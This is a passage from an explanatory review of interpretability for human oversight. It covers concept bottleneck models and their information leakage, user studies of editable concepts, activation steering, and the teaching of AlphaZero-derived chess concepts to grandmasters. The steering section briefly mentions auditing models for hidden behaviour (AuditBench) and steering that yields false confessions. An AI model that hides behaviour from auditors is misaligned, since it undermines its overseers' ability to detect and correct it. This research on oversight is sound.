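The apartment and review experiments used people with no special training, on tasks that took seconds or minutes and mattered little to them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested one kind of model in one neighbourhood, and their clearest result concerns a hypothetical apartment. Bansal and colleagues excluded ambiguous reviews and warn that their findings may not apply to experts such as doctors. The figures from these studies are therefore a poor guide to how often a radiologist would accept a wrong diagnosis.

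It is less clear whether the results would be better or worse with other people. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. Experts have more knowledge to check an explanation against. The doctors who saw the asthma rule could explain it because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia. The trivia players had both expertise and a strong wish to win, and nearly all the teams used their AI well.

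Expertise in machine learning does not seem to be enough for people to use explanations well. Wortman Vaughan's *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a 2020 study in which Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists interpretability tools and data with planted faults. One fault, involving missing values, showed up as an odd effect at age 38. A participant saw that this age had the largest positive effect on predicted income and did not know why, but decided that it made sense. Others trusted the tools because they were popular or publicly available. In a follow-up survey of 197 people, those shown false scores for how much each feature mattered were less confident that the explanations were reasonable, but no more suspicious of the model or the tool.

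## Letting people correct a model through its concepts

People who can only accept or reject an AI's answer must discard the whole answer even when they know that only one step was wrong. If they could see and change that step, they could keep the rest. This would give them control that an explanation alone does not.

### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and gives four conditions for achieving it. The overseer must be able to change the system or its effects (causal power), know enough to see what to do and when (epistemic access), be able to decide on an action and carry it out (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

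Each condition can fail while others hold. A factory worker with a broken stop button has no causal power over the robot, however well she understands it. The supervisor of a fleet of self-driving cars may have every control she needs but find the job so dull that her attention wanders. A prejudiced admissions officer could do harm by overriding a system's rankings.

Sterz and colleagues expect explanations to improve epistemic access, which is only one of the four conditions. Others depend more on the job than on the model. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, suggests people are more likely to have fitting intentions if designers make the work motivating and satisfying.

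Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

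Sterz and colleagues link understanding and interpreting a system to epistemic access, and overriding and stopping it to causal power and self-control. They find little in the Act about intentions. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, so some providers may be able to comply with clear documentation and a reliable confidence score. Courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight, and Sterz and colleagues think the Act's wording is too vague to give courts enough guidance.

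These duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification. For AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

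### A bottleneck of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model shows its user an intermediate step and lets her change it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design for modern neural networks. The first part of the model, g, turns an input x into scores for concepts that people have named in advance, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray. The second part, f, calculates the answer from these scores alone:

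ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Suppose a model grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3, using three concepts scored from 0 to 1. These are a narrowed joint space (c₁), a bone spur (c₂) and calcification (c₃). With invented weights,

ŷ = 0.2 + 1.4c₁ + 1.0c₂ + 0.4c₃

For one patient, g gives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so the grade is 0.2 + 1.26 + 0.80 + 0.04 = 2.3. The radiologist agrees that the joint space is narrowed but recognises the "spur" as a flaw in the image. She sets c₂ to 0, and the grade falls to 1.5. She can also test how much the narrowing affects the original grade by keeping c₂ at 0.8 and setting c₁ to 0, which gives 1.04.

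Her correction affects one patient, whereas editing a term of the pneumonia model changes the rule for every patient. Her correction also fixes only mistakes in g. If f gave too much weight to bone spurs, the grade would be wrong even if all the concepts were correct.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In the independent version, f learns from the true concepts as people have labelled them. In the sequential version, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores, including its errors. In the joint version, both parts learn together by minimising

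error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

A small λ allows the concept scores to depart from their intended meaning if that improves the answer.

### Accuracy before and after corrections

The team used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. For comparison, they trained standard networks without the concepts. In a separate test of shortcut features, they gave each bird species its own type of background during training and then shuffled the backgrounds. The knee error is the root mean square difference between the predicted and true grades.

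| Model | Knee error | Birds misidentified | Birds misidentified, backgrounds shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task, and the joint version recovered most of the lost accuracy. The bottleneck also gave some protection against the background shortcut. Several species share a concept such as black wings, so each concept appeared against several backgrounds in training, and the background predicted the concepts less reliably than it predicted the species.

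Concept labels can help developers even without a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues trained another network to predict the concepts as a side task, without basing its answer on them. It misidentified 16.2% of the birds, fewer than any model in the table. But a bottleneck lets users change a model's answer by correcting its concepts, which they cannot do with this network.

To measure how much corrections help, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also became substantially more accurate, though this required correcting several groups of concepts. The independent version improved the most, probably because its f was trained on true concepts.

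The researchers took these corrections from the labels, which they assumed to be right, instead of having a person make them. Radiologists also use the same knee concepts to assign grades, so it is unsurprising that correcting the concepts improved the model's grades. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that only human studies could show whether a radiologist working with the model would outperform either alone.

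### Hidden information in the concept scores

A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates this with handwritten digits, using "4" and "5" as concepts to classify each digit as odd or even. If all ten digits are equally common, these two concepts are enough to classify every 4 and 5 correctly, but the other eight digits can only be guessed. The best possible accuracy is then 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%.

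But g produces scores such as 0.08 or 0.001 instead of a plain "no". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 2 does, so f may learn that 0.08 usually means a 9 and answer "odd". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the scores preserve some of the structure of the original image. Researchers call this information leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy a model has beyond what the true concepts allow:

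Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy with true concepts, 0)

If the digit model were right 90% of the time, Λ would be 30 percentage points. Its user would see "not a 4, not a 5" and could not tell why it had answered "odd". If she replaced 0.08 with the true value of 0, she would delete the information that f relied on, and her correct edit could produce a wrong answer. Koh and colleagues saw a mild case of this in a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, whose error rose slightly when they gave it the true concepts.

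The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before f receives it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that the model cannot leak if g also learns without regard to the final task. Separate training alone is not enough, because *Promises and Pitfalls* found leakage in sequential models too. But rounding would limit the digit model to 60% accuracy.

This loss of accuracy is greatest when the list of concepts leaves out much of what the task requires. Leakage is also more likely then, according to *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Developers can give an incomplete model a side channel, a direct connection from the input to the answer, but it may respond to the same features as the concepts. In the knee example, the side channel might add 0.5 to the grade because of the apparent bone spur, and setting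 c₂ to 0 would not remove that 0.5.

Another design, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with many numbers to avoid losing accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this design may leak even more. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), partly because forcing a model to use only the listed concepts can make its answers much worse. This defence is reasonable if nobody intends to correct the model, but people who are supposed to oversee it through its concepts need to know that a correction will have the effect they expect.

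### Who supplies the concepts

Labelling 112 concepts in each of 11,788 photographs would take 1.3 million judgements. Koh and colleagues reduced the noise in the bird labels by majority vote, giving every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a bird photographed from behind may be labelled with a striped breast that isn't visible. In the knee task, the labelling effort was partly offset by a reduced need for training data, since a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard network trained on all of it.

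AI can take over some of this work. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) cites several methods that extract concepts with vision-language models, which relate images to text. For example, a language model might propose "white throat" as a useful concept for birds, and a vision-language model could then score each photograph for it. Sparse autoencoders differ in that people or another AI name their features only after training.

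Either way, the name may not fit the feature. If a feature labelled "white throat" responds to any pale patch near the head, a user who switches it off may change more than she intended. Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on a standard network got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models, so it can be harder to recover concepts from a network that was not trained on them. Developers can check the names against a small set of human labels, which still takes much less work than labelling all the training data. Marks and colleagues removed gender features from a profession classifier, which suggests that people can make useful corrections with autoencoder features, at least when the features are easy to recognise.

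### Doctors and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's own corrections help. In their first study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology, some of them trainees, each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions. All could see and change the model's concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and one group also saw heatmaps.

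The model was correct on 70% of these images, and the doctors were correct on 78.3% with its help. But no group worked without the model, so the doctors might have done just as well alone. Doctors who changed concepts were hardly more accurate than those who did not (78.6% against 78.0%).

Seven doctors made 93 changes to the model's concepts, of which only 14 altered its diagnosis. Nearly half of the changes seem to have been tests of how the model would respond. The changes generally kept the concepts at least as accurate as before, but they did not make the diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors did. Some of these concepts came close to being what Sterz and colleagues would call a pseudo-option, a control that makes no relevant difference.

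Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. Doctors agreed with its initial diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they changed a concept and on 81.8% of the others. The researchers conclude that corrections help people calibrate their trust, because 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy. A simpler explanation is that doctors changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

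In the second study, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from one of two models. The better model chose the right move on 98.9% of test images and the worse one on 81.3%. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. The table shows how often players chose the right move, leaving out the groups that also saw heatmaps. Before getting advice, players chose correctly 74.4% of the time.

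| What players had | With the better model | With the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, made no changes | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, made changes | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who saw the concepts did better than those who saw only the advice (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test). Changing concepts did not significantly improve accuracy, although the figures for the worse model are encouraging. Corrections should help more when a model makes more mistakes. But the players chose whether to make changes, and each of the eight groups had only about 13 people.

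Seeing or changing the concepts also made players agree with the model more often. They agreed 86.7% of the time when they changed a concept and 77.1% when they did not. Furby and colleagues consider some of this trust misplaced, and other kinds of explanation have also led people to rely on models too much. Players using the better model, however, would have done better to follow its advice more often, since even the most accurate group fell well short of the model's 98.9% accuracy.

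### Larger experiments with emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 people in total. Participants judged whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The AI used six concepts and was right in 80% of cases. Participants did not find out the correct answers as they went along.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
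|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did significantly better than people without AI in both experiments, but not significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answer. Concepts helped most clearly on emails that the AI got wrong, where they raised accuracy from 55% to 68%. This suggests they helped people reject bad advice, which few explanations do. But the result was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the sparrow experiment did not replicate it.

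About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the AI's answer alone (p = 0.049). They may simply have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because excluding the non-users made no difference on the emails.

The accuracy of people's corrections may help explain why the two tasks differed. On sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts but also 5% of the right ones. Suppose that every change reverses a yes-or-no value and that a share w of the concepts is wrong. The changes then make the concepts more accurate overall only if

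0.33w > 0.05(1 − w)

This requires w to be above 13%. On emails, people changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, so w would have to be above 29%. People can more easily check whether a bird has a striped chest than whether an email conveys "time pressure", and some of the apparent mistakes on emails may be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

People who made changes rated the AI's ability to outperform a novice slightly lower than people who saw only its answer did, but the two groups' overall trust in it did not differ significantly. Noticing wrong concepts may have lowered the first group's opinion of the AI, which would be sensible given that it is wrong one time in five.

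Designers could make each correction more useful. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage* describes models that also apply a correction to related concepts, models that learn to reuse earlier corrections, and models that pass particular concepts to an expert. Passing concepts to an expert might work well for people who would otherwise never look for mistakes, as long as the model allows for the expert's mistakes too.

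### Steering a language model

Most language models have no bottleneck of named concepts through which people could correct them. Steering changes their activations h directly, by adding a concept vector v while the model writes:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength and direction of the change. If v represents flattery and the online shop's chatbot flatters its customers, an engineer can make α negative and adjust it until the replies sound right. She can do this for any trait that has a vector, but she can correct a particular false belief or step of reasoning only if she can find a vector for it.

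Steering can have side effects because directions overlap. Suppose v = (1, 0) and the model's politeness depends on w · h, with w = (0.6, 0.8). Steering changes this quantity by α(w · v), so setting α to −2 to reduce flattery also lowers politeness by 1.2. Koh and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, noting that finding a combination of activations that predicts a concept does not show how to change that concept alone. Steering can also do less than intended if the network represents the same property elsewhere, as the CoinRun agent seems to have done with buzzsaws.

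Some methods have larger side effects than others. Activation capping did not lower scores for general ability, perhaps partly because it changes activations only when they leave the normal range. Steering towards honesty in AuditBench, however, often produced false confessions.

A user can often get a similar change by asking for it. Writing "don't flatter me" in a prompt requires no access to activations, and users can ask for changes for which nobody has found a vector. Users of a closed model can steer it only if the company provides a control. AuditBench's auditor also did better with prefilling than with steering towards honesty, although it was trying to uncover hidden behaviour, not change the model's manner.

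Steering has two advantages over prompting. An engineer can adjust its strength in small steps, and a user cannot switch it off by typing a new instruction. Capping worked even on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. These advantages matter more to a company that wants to enforce a limit than to a customer who wants shorter or plainer answers. To choose between the two methods for the shop's chatbot, the engineer could adjust each until flattery falls by the same amount, then compare how much accuracy and politeness the chatbot loses under each.

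## Extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

People can correct a model's concepts only where their own are better. Computers have outplayed the best human chess players for decades, so in chess people have more to gain from learning a model's concepts than from correcting them. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good program to study because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

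AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore many continuations before the program chooses a move.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already have. They explain in their 2021 preprint that if they had found none, closer study would probably not have been useful.

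The researchers wrote each concept as a function of the position. One function returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and another scores how freely the player's pieces can move. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers wrote its rules for judging positions, and the researchers wrote 116 more. For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe on every layer of the network at many stages of its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

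The probes recovered many of the concepts, at least in part. Accuracy was typically low at every layer until about 32,000 of the million training steps. Later in training, accuracy rose over the first ten or so of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off. Probes on the raw position, or on a network with random weights, often did badly, so training had made this information easier to extract.

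To test more directly whether AlphaZero uses this information, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's estimate of the game's result from the concepts alone. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the best-fitting weights settled near the values beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. King safety and mobility became important later in training than material (the total value of a player's pieces). These results are still correlations, but they relate the concepts to the network's output, not only to its activations.

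Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, reached similar conclusions without probes. Before seeing the other results, he compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He judged that the earliest version had a crude understanding of material and that later versions differed mainly in how well they handled king safety. For concepts that people already have, an expert could therefore work out much of how AlphaZero learned them by studying its games.

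The probes reveal less about the second half of the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that its layers either select moves or compute features they did not probe for. They also split the activations into components automatically, but most of those in later layers remain unexplained. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to predict from the activations as AlphaZero grew stronger.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes for six strategic concepts reached up to about 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% in layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers represent chess in increasingly alien ways. A less dramatic explanation is that layers near the output have finished using a concept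 and no longer keep it in a form that a simple probe can read.

Accuracy also fell when Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position. For probes that detect knights on strong advanced squares, it fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They take this as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of learning principles. But the positions were also unfamiliar to the probes, which could account for part of the fall.

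### Finding a vector behind a plan

Activations that match no human concept might represent ideas that people lack, or nothing useful. In the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including several of McGrath's co-authors, proposed a way to tell which. A revised version appeared in PNAS in 2025.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They look for concepts that motivate a plan, which is a purposeful sequence of moves. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, so their method will miss any that don't.

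The researchers selected positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. Positions where they disagree are likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late in its training.

In one of the team's examples, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that only this plan keeps White's advantage.

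AlphaZero's search tree contains the line of play it prefers and others that it rejected, either because it estimated their value to be lower or because it explored them less. The researchers record the activations of one layer after each move of these lines. They then solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ J

Here z⁺ₜ is the vector of activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the vector of activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at step j. T is the length of the lines, and J is the last step at which the team looks for a rejected line. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, and keeping it small pushes most entries to zero. The researchers want a vector that uses as few activations as possible and scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones at every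 step. A vector of zeros also meets these conditions as written, so in practice a solver needs another constraint, such as requiring each difference to be at least 1.

Suppose a layer has three activations and there is one rejected line. Subtracting its activations from those of the preferred line gives (2, −1, 0) after the first move, (1, 2, 1) after the second and (1, 0, −2) after the third. Only the first activation is higher in the preferred line after all three moves. With a required difference of 1, the solution is v = (1, 0, 0), which puts the preferred line ahead by 2, 1 and 1.

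When the purpose of a plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them may be arbitrary. They tested the general approach on concepts that people had already labelled and found that it needed few examples to produce good vectors.

New concepts have no labels to check against. A few lines of play from one position provide far fewer conditions than a large layer has activations, and one of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384, so many vectors can satisfy the conditions by coincidence and mean nothing outside that position. The researchers used two filters to remove these vectors and those for concepts people already have.

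### Testing whether a weaker network can learn the concept

If a vector captures a real idea, it should also fit other positions. The researchers ran AlphaZero's search on more positions and kept those where v again scored the preferred line at least as high as a rejected one at every step. They call these positions prototypes. They then used the prototypes to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero:

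1. **Choose a student.** This is the latest saved version of the network that prefers the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's test prototypes.
2. **Teach it.** The student trains on a separate set of prototypes until its move probabilities come closer to those of the final network. In symbols, training reduces Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x)), where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and the sum runs over the training prototypes x.
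3. **Test it** by counting how often the student and teacher now prefer the same move on prototypes that the student has not trained on.

Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. A student that made 50 passes through a small training set of a concept's prototypes reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

Students who learned from prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good teaching material in general. Some of what the students learned from them was not specific to the concept, and the same may be true of people.

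This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the high rate to the rule for choosing a student, which must be a version of the network that disagrees with the final one on most of the test prototypes. Many candidates may therefore have failed because no saved version met this requirement, not because their prototypes were useless for teaching.

A concept that passes the filter may already be known to people. In the results that the team presents in detail, the student was AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps. In McGrath and colleagues' experiment, the version at that stage lost all 100 of its games against the version from 32,000 steps, and Kramnik considered its understanding of material crude. A grandmaster may already know much that such a student still has to learn.

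### Testing whether the concept is missing from human games

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, the last of the main layers, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. In the layer that selects moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions covered nearly the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human ones. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts absent from human games, and searched for new concepts in these two layers.

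They then tested each candidate separately. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the main directions of a set of activations. If h₁, …, hₖ are the first k directions for human games and a₁, …, aₖ are those for AlphaZero's, the novelty score of a concept vector v is

min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Each half of the formula measures how much of v remains after the best attempt to build it from one set of directions. The score is positive if AlphaZero's directions leave less unexplained. For example, let v = (3, 4) and k = 1, with (1, 0) as the human direction and (0, 1) as AlphaZero's. The human direction can reproduce the 3 but not the 4, which leaves 4² = 16. AlphaZero's leaves 3² = 9, so the score is 7. (The published formula takes its directions from the matrix U of the decomposition. Since each row of the data is a position, directions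 in activation space should come from the other matrix, V.)

A concept passes the second filter only if its score is positive for every k that the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 vectors, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A concept can pass the novelty filter without being new to people. The candidates came from positions in AlphaZero's own games, which gave AlphaZero's directions an advantage. There is also no minimum score, so a concept can pass if AlphaZero's directions fit it only slightly better than those from human games. Most importantly, the filter measures what appears in a sample of human games, not what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up because opponents avoid it. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept they call new may be closely related to familiar ones,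 and that the novelty may be in how and where AlphaZero applies them.

### Four world champions and 13 concepts

Finally, the researchers tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. The study had three phases:

1. The player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, by finding the right continuation from one of its prototypes.
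2. The player studied the same puzzles together with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player tried to solve four new puzzles for each concept.

The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random. They never told the players which puzzles belonged together or described any concept in words. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, but the second phase repeated the puzzles from the first, so only 24 to 32 were different.

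| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The published paper does not give totals, but the rows of its table add up to 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) after. The preprint gave player 4 a final score of 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16. The published table has 7 of 15 but still lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which is consistent with the preprint's score.

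Schut and colleagues describe in detail one concept whose student solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn move has weakened the protection around the king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad exchange. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on its old square.

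In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and afterwards called the idea useful but "not natural".

Schut and colleagues suggest that these two plans both exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or defensive aims, often by improving the placement of White's pieces, but they admit that the common element may not be clear. They also built a graph of how this vector relates to vectors for known concepts, and found links to the space that White controls and to recapturing pieces. These are familiar ideas, so anything new here is probably in the combination.

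The players' scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. A concept that a network can learn may still be too hard for a person to learn from four examples. Schut and colleagues also mention that puzzles varied in difficulty and that players may have overthought some of them. Someone who has just seen a dozen counterintuitive solutions might well reject a natural move that is right.

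### How much of the improvement chance could explain

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. That standard error seems too small. If eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, instead of the seven that the published figures imply.

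If we treat each puzzle as an independent trial, the rise from 25% to 47% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40 percentage points. The players probably improved, then, but the improvement could have been very small. Much of it also came from player 1, who had solved nothing at first and could not have done worse. The other three together went from 33% to 49%, which could plausibly be due to chance.

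Results for single concepts are even less certain, because players saw different puzzles before and after the teaching. Suppose a player could solve two of a concept's eight puzzles without any teaching. If the puzzles are split at random between the first and last phases, four in each, both solvable ones land in the last phase 21% of the time, and the player appears to improve from none of four to two of four. Schut and colleagues cite this same improvement as evidence that people can learn the concept described above. With 13 concepts, a few such cases would not be surprising.

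Random allocation prevents the researchers from putting easier puzzles last, and more puzzles or more players would reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the published paper, the researchers acknowledge that they need a larger study to draw statistical conclusions. They say in the preprint's abstract that they had shown that people can extract and learn such hidden knowledge, but in the published abstract they call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

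### What the players may have learned instead

Even a large and certain improvement would not show that the players had learned these particular concepts, because studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may have taught them to look for quiet or strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that world champions are less likely to be affected because they search for unusual ideas anyway. This is reasonable, but the study gives no way to check it, and the experiment with networks suggests that learners pick up more from prototypes than the concept they illustrate.

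A control group would help show whether players learn from the concepts. Half the players could study the concept puzzles, and the other half could study equally difficult positions from AlphaZero's games that share no concept. If the first group then improved more on the same test, grouping the puzzles by concept vector must have helped. Researchers could also teach one concept and test players on another, since a general taste for strange moves would help equally with both.

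The study also counted an answer as correct only if the player found the same continuation as AlphaZero, which is a problem because many chess positions have two moves that are about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. One trained network gave one defence a probability of 92.8%, while another gave it 5.5% and strongly preferred an alternative. Many experts consider the two defences equally good, but if this position were a puzzle, the correct answer would depend on which network was used to set it.

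Schut and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving out lines that AlphaZero rates about equally. However, they compare the preferred line only with particular rejected ones, not with every move a grandmaster might choose. A fairer score would measure how much worse the player's move was than the best one, according to both AlphaZero and an independent program such as a modern version of Stockfish. Learning to imitate AlphaZero's choices would then raise a player's score only if the moves were better.

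The study also did not test whether the players won more games. It measured their agreement with AlphaZero on selected puzzles shortly after they had studied similar ones. It is unknown whether they remembered the ideas a month later, or recognised a chance to use them when nobody had told them that a position was a puzzle. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a LessWrong forum post, summarises the preprint as showing that grandmasters can improve their own play by watching AlphaZero, which is a broader claim than the experiment tested.

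### What access to the network added

The players saw positions and AlphaZero's continuations, not the concept vectors themselves. Anyone who can run the program could show them such material, and grandmasters already use chess programs this way to prepare for games. The team used the network's internals to choose and group the positions, so interpretability helped only to the extent that these puzzles were better than the best ones somebody could choose without looking inside the network.

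The method itself includes a strong candidate for such a comparison. The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, which can be found using only the versions' preferred moves. A coach could take puzzles directly from that pool, or pick positions where AlphaZero disagrees with grandmasters. The control in the network experiment was weaker because it used random positions from AlphaZero's games, many of which may not have been instructive.

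Grouping puzzles by concept might still be valuable. Chess teachers often give students several puzzles on one theme so they notice what the solutions share, and a concept vector could supply themes that no teacher has thought of. But the grandmasters received their puzzles without labels, so they would have had to discover the groups. Telling them which puzzles belong together would be a simple change and might show more clearly whether the groups help. As another improvement, Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

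Lomasov and colleagues later adapted the sparse-vector method to another chess network, their own transformer, but used it to look for six concepts that people had already labelled. They did not teach anyone, so they did not test whether grandmasters would improve again. Other teams cannot repeat the whole AlphaZero study because the program's code and games are proprietary, but they could search for concepts in Lc0, an open-source program based on the same design. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles from their human study, so other researchers could give them to new players and add the missing control group.

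## What people learn from machine behaviour with and without explanations

The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what AlphaZero's solutions had in common. If people can learn this way, watching a machine may be enough to learn from it, even if they don't understand it.

Two papers together suggest that Go players have adopted at least one move from a machine without knowing the idea behind it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was of a type that players learn from a young age to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes DeepMind's David Silver as saying that people now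 consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. However, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that the general concept behind the move is still not understood.

### Seventy years of professional Go

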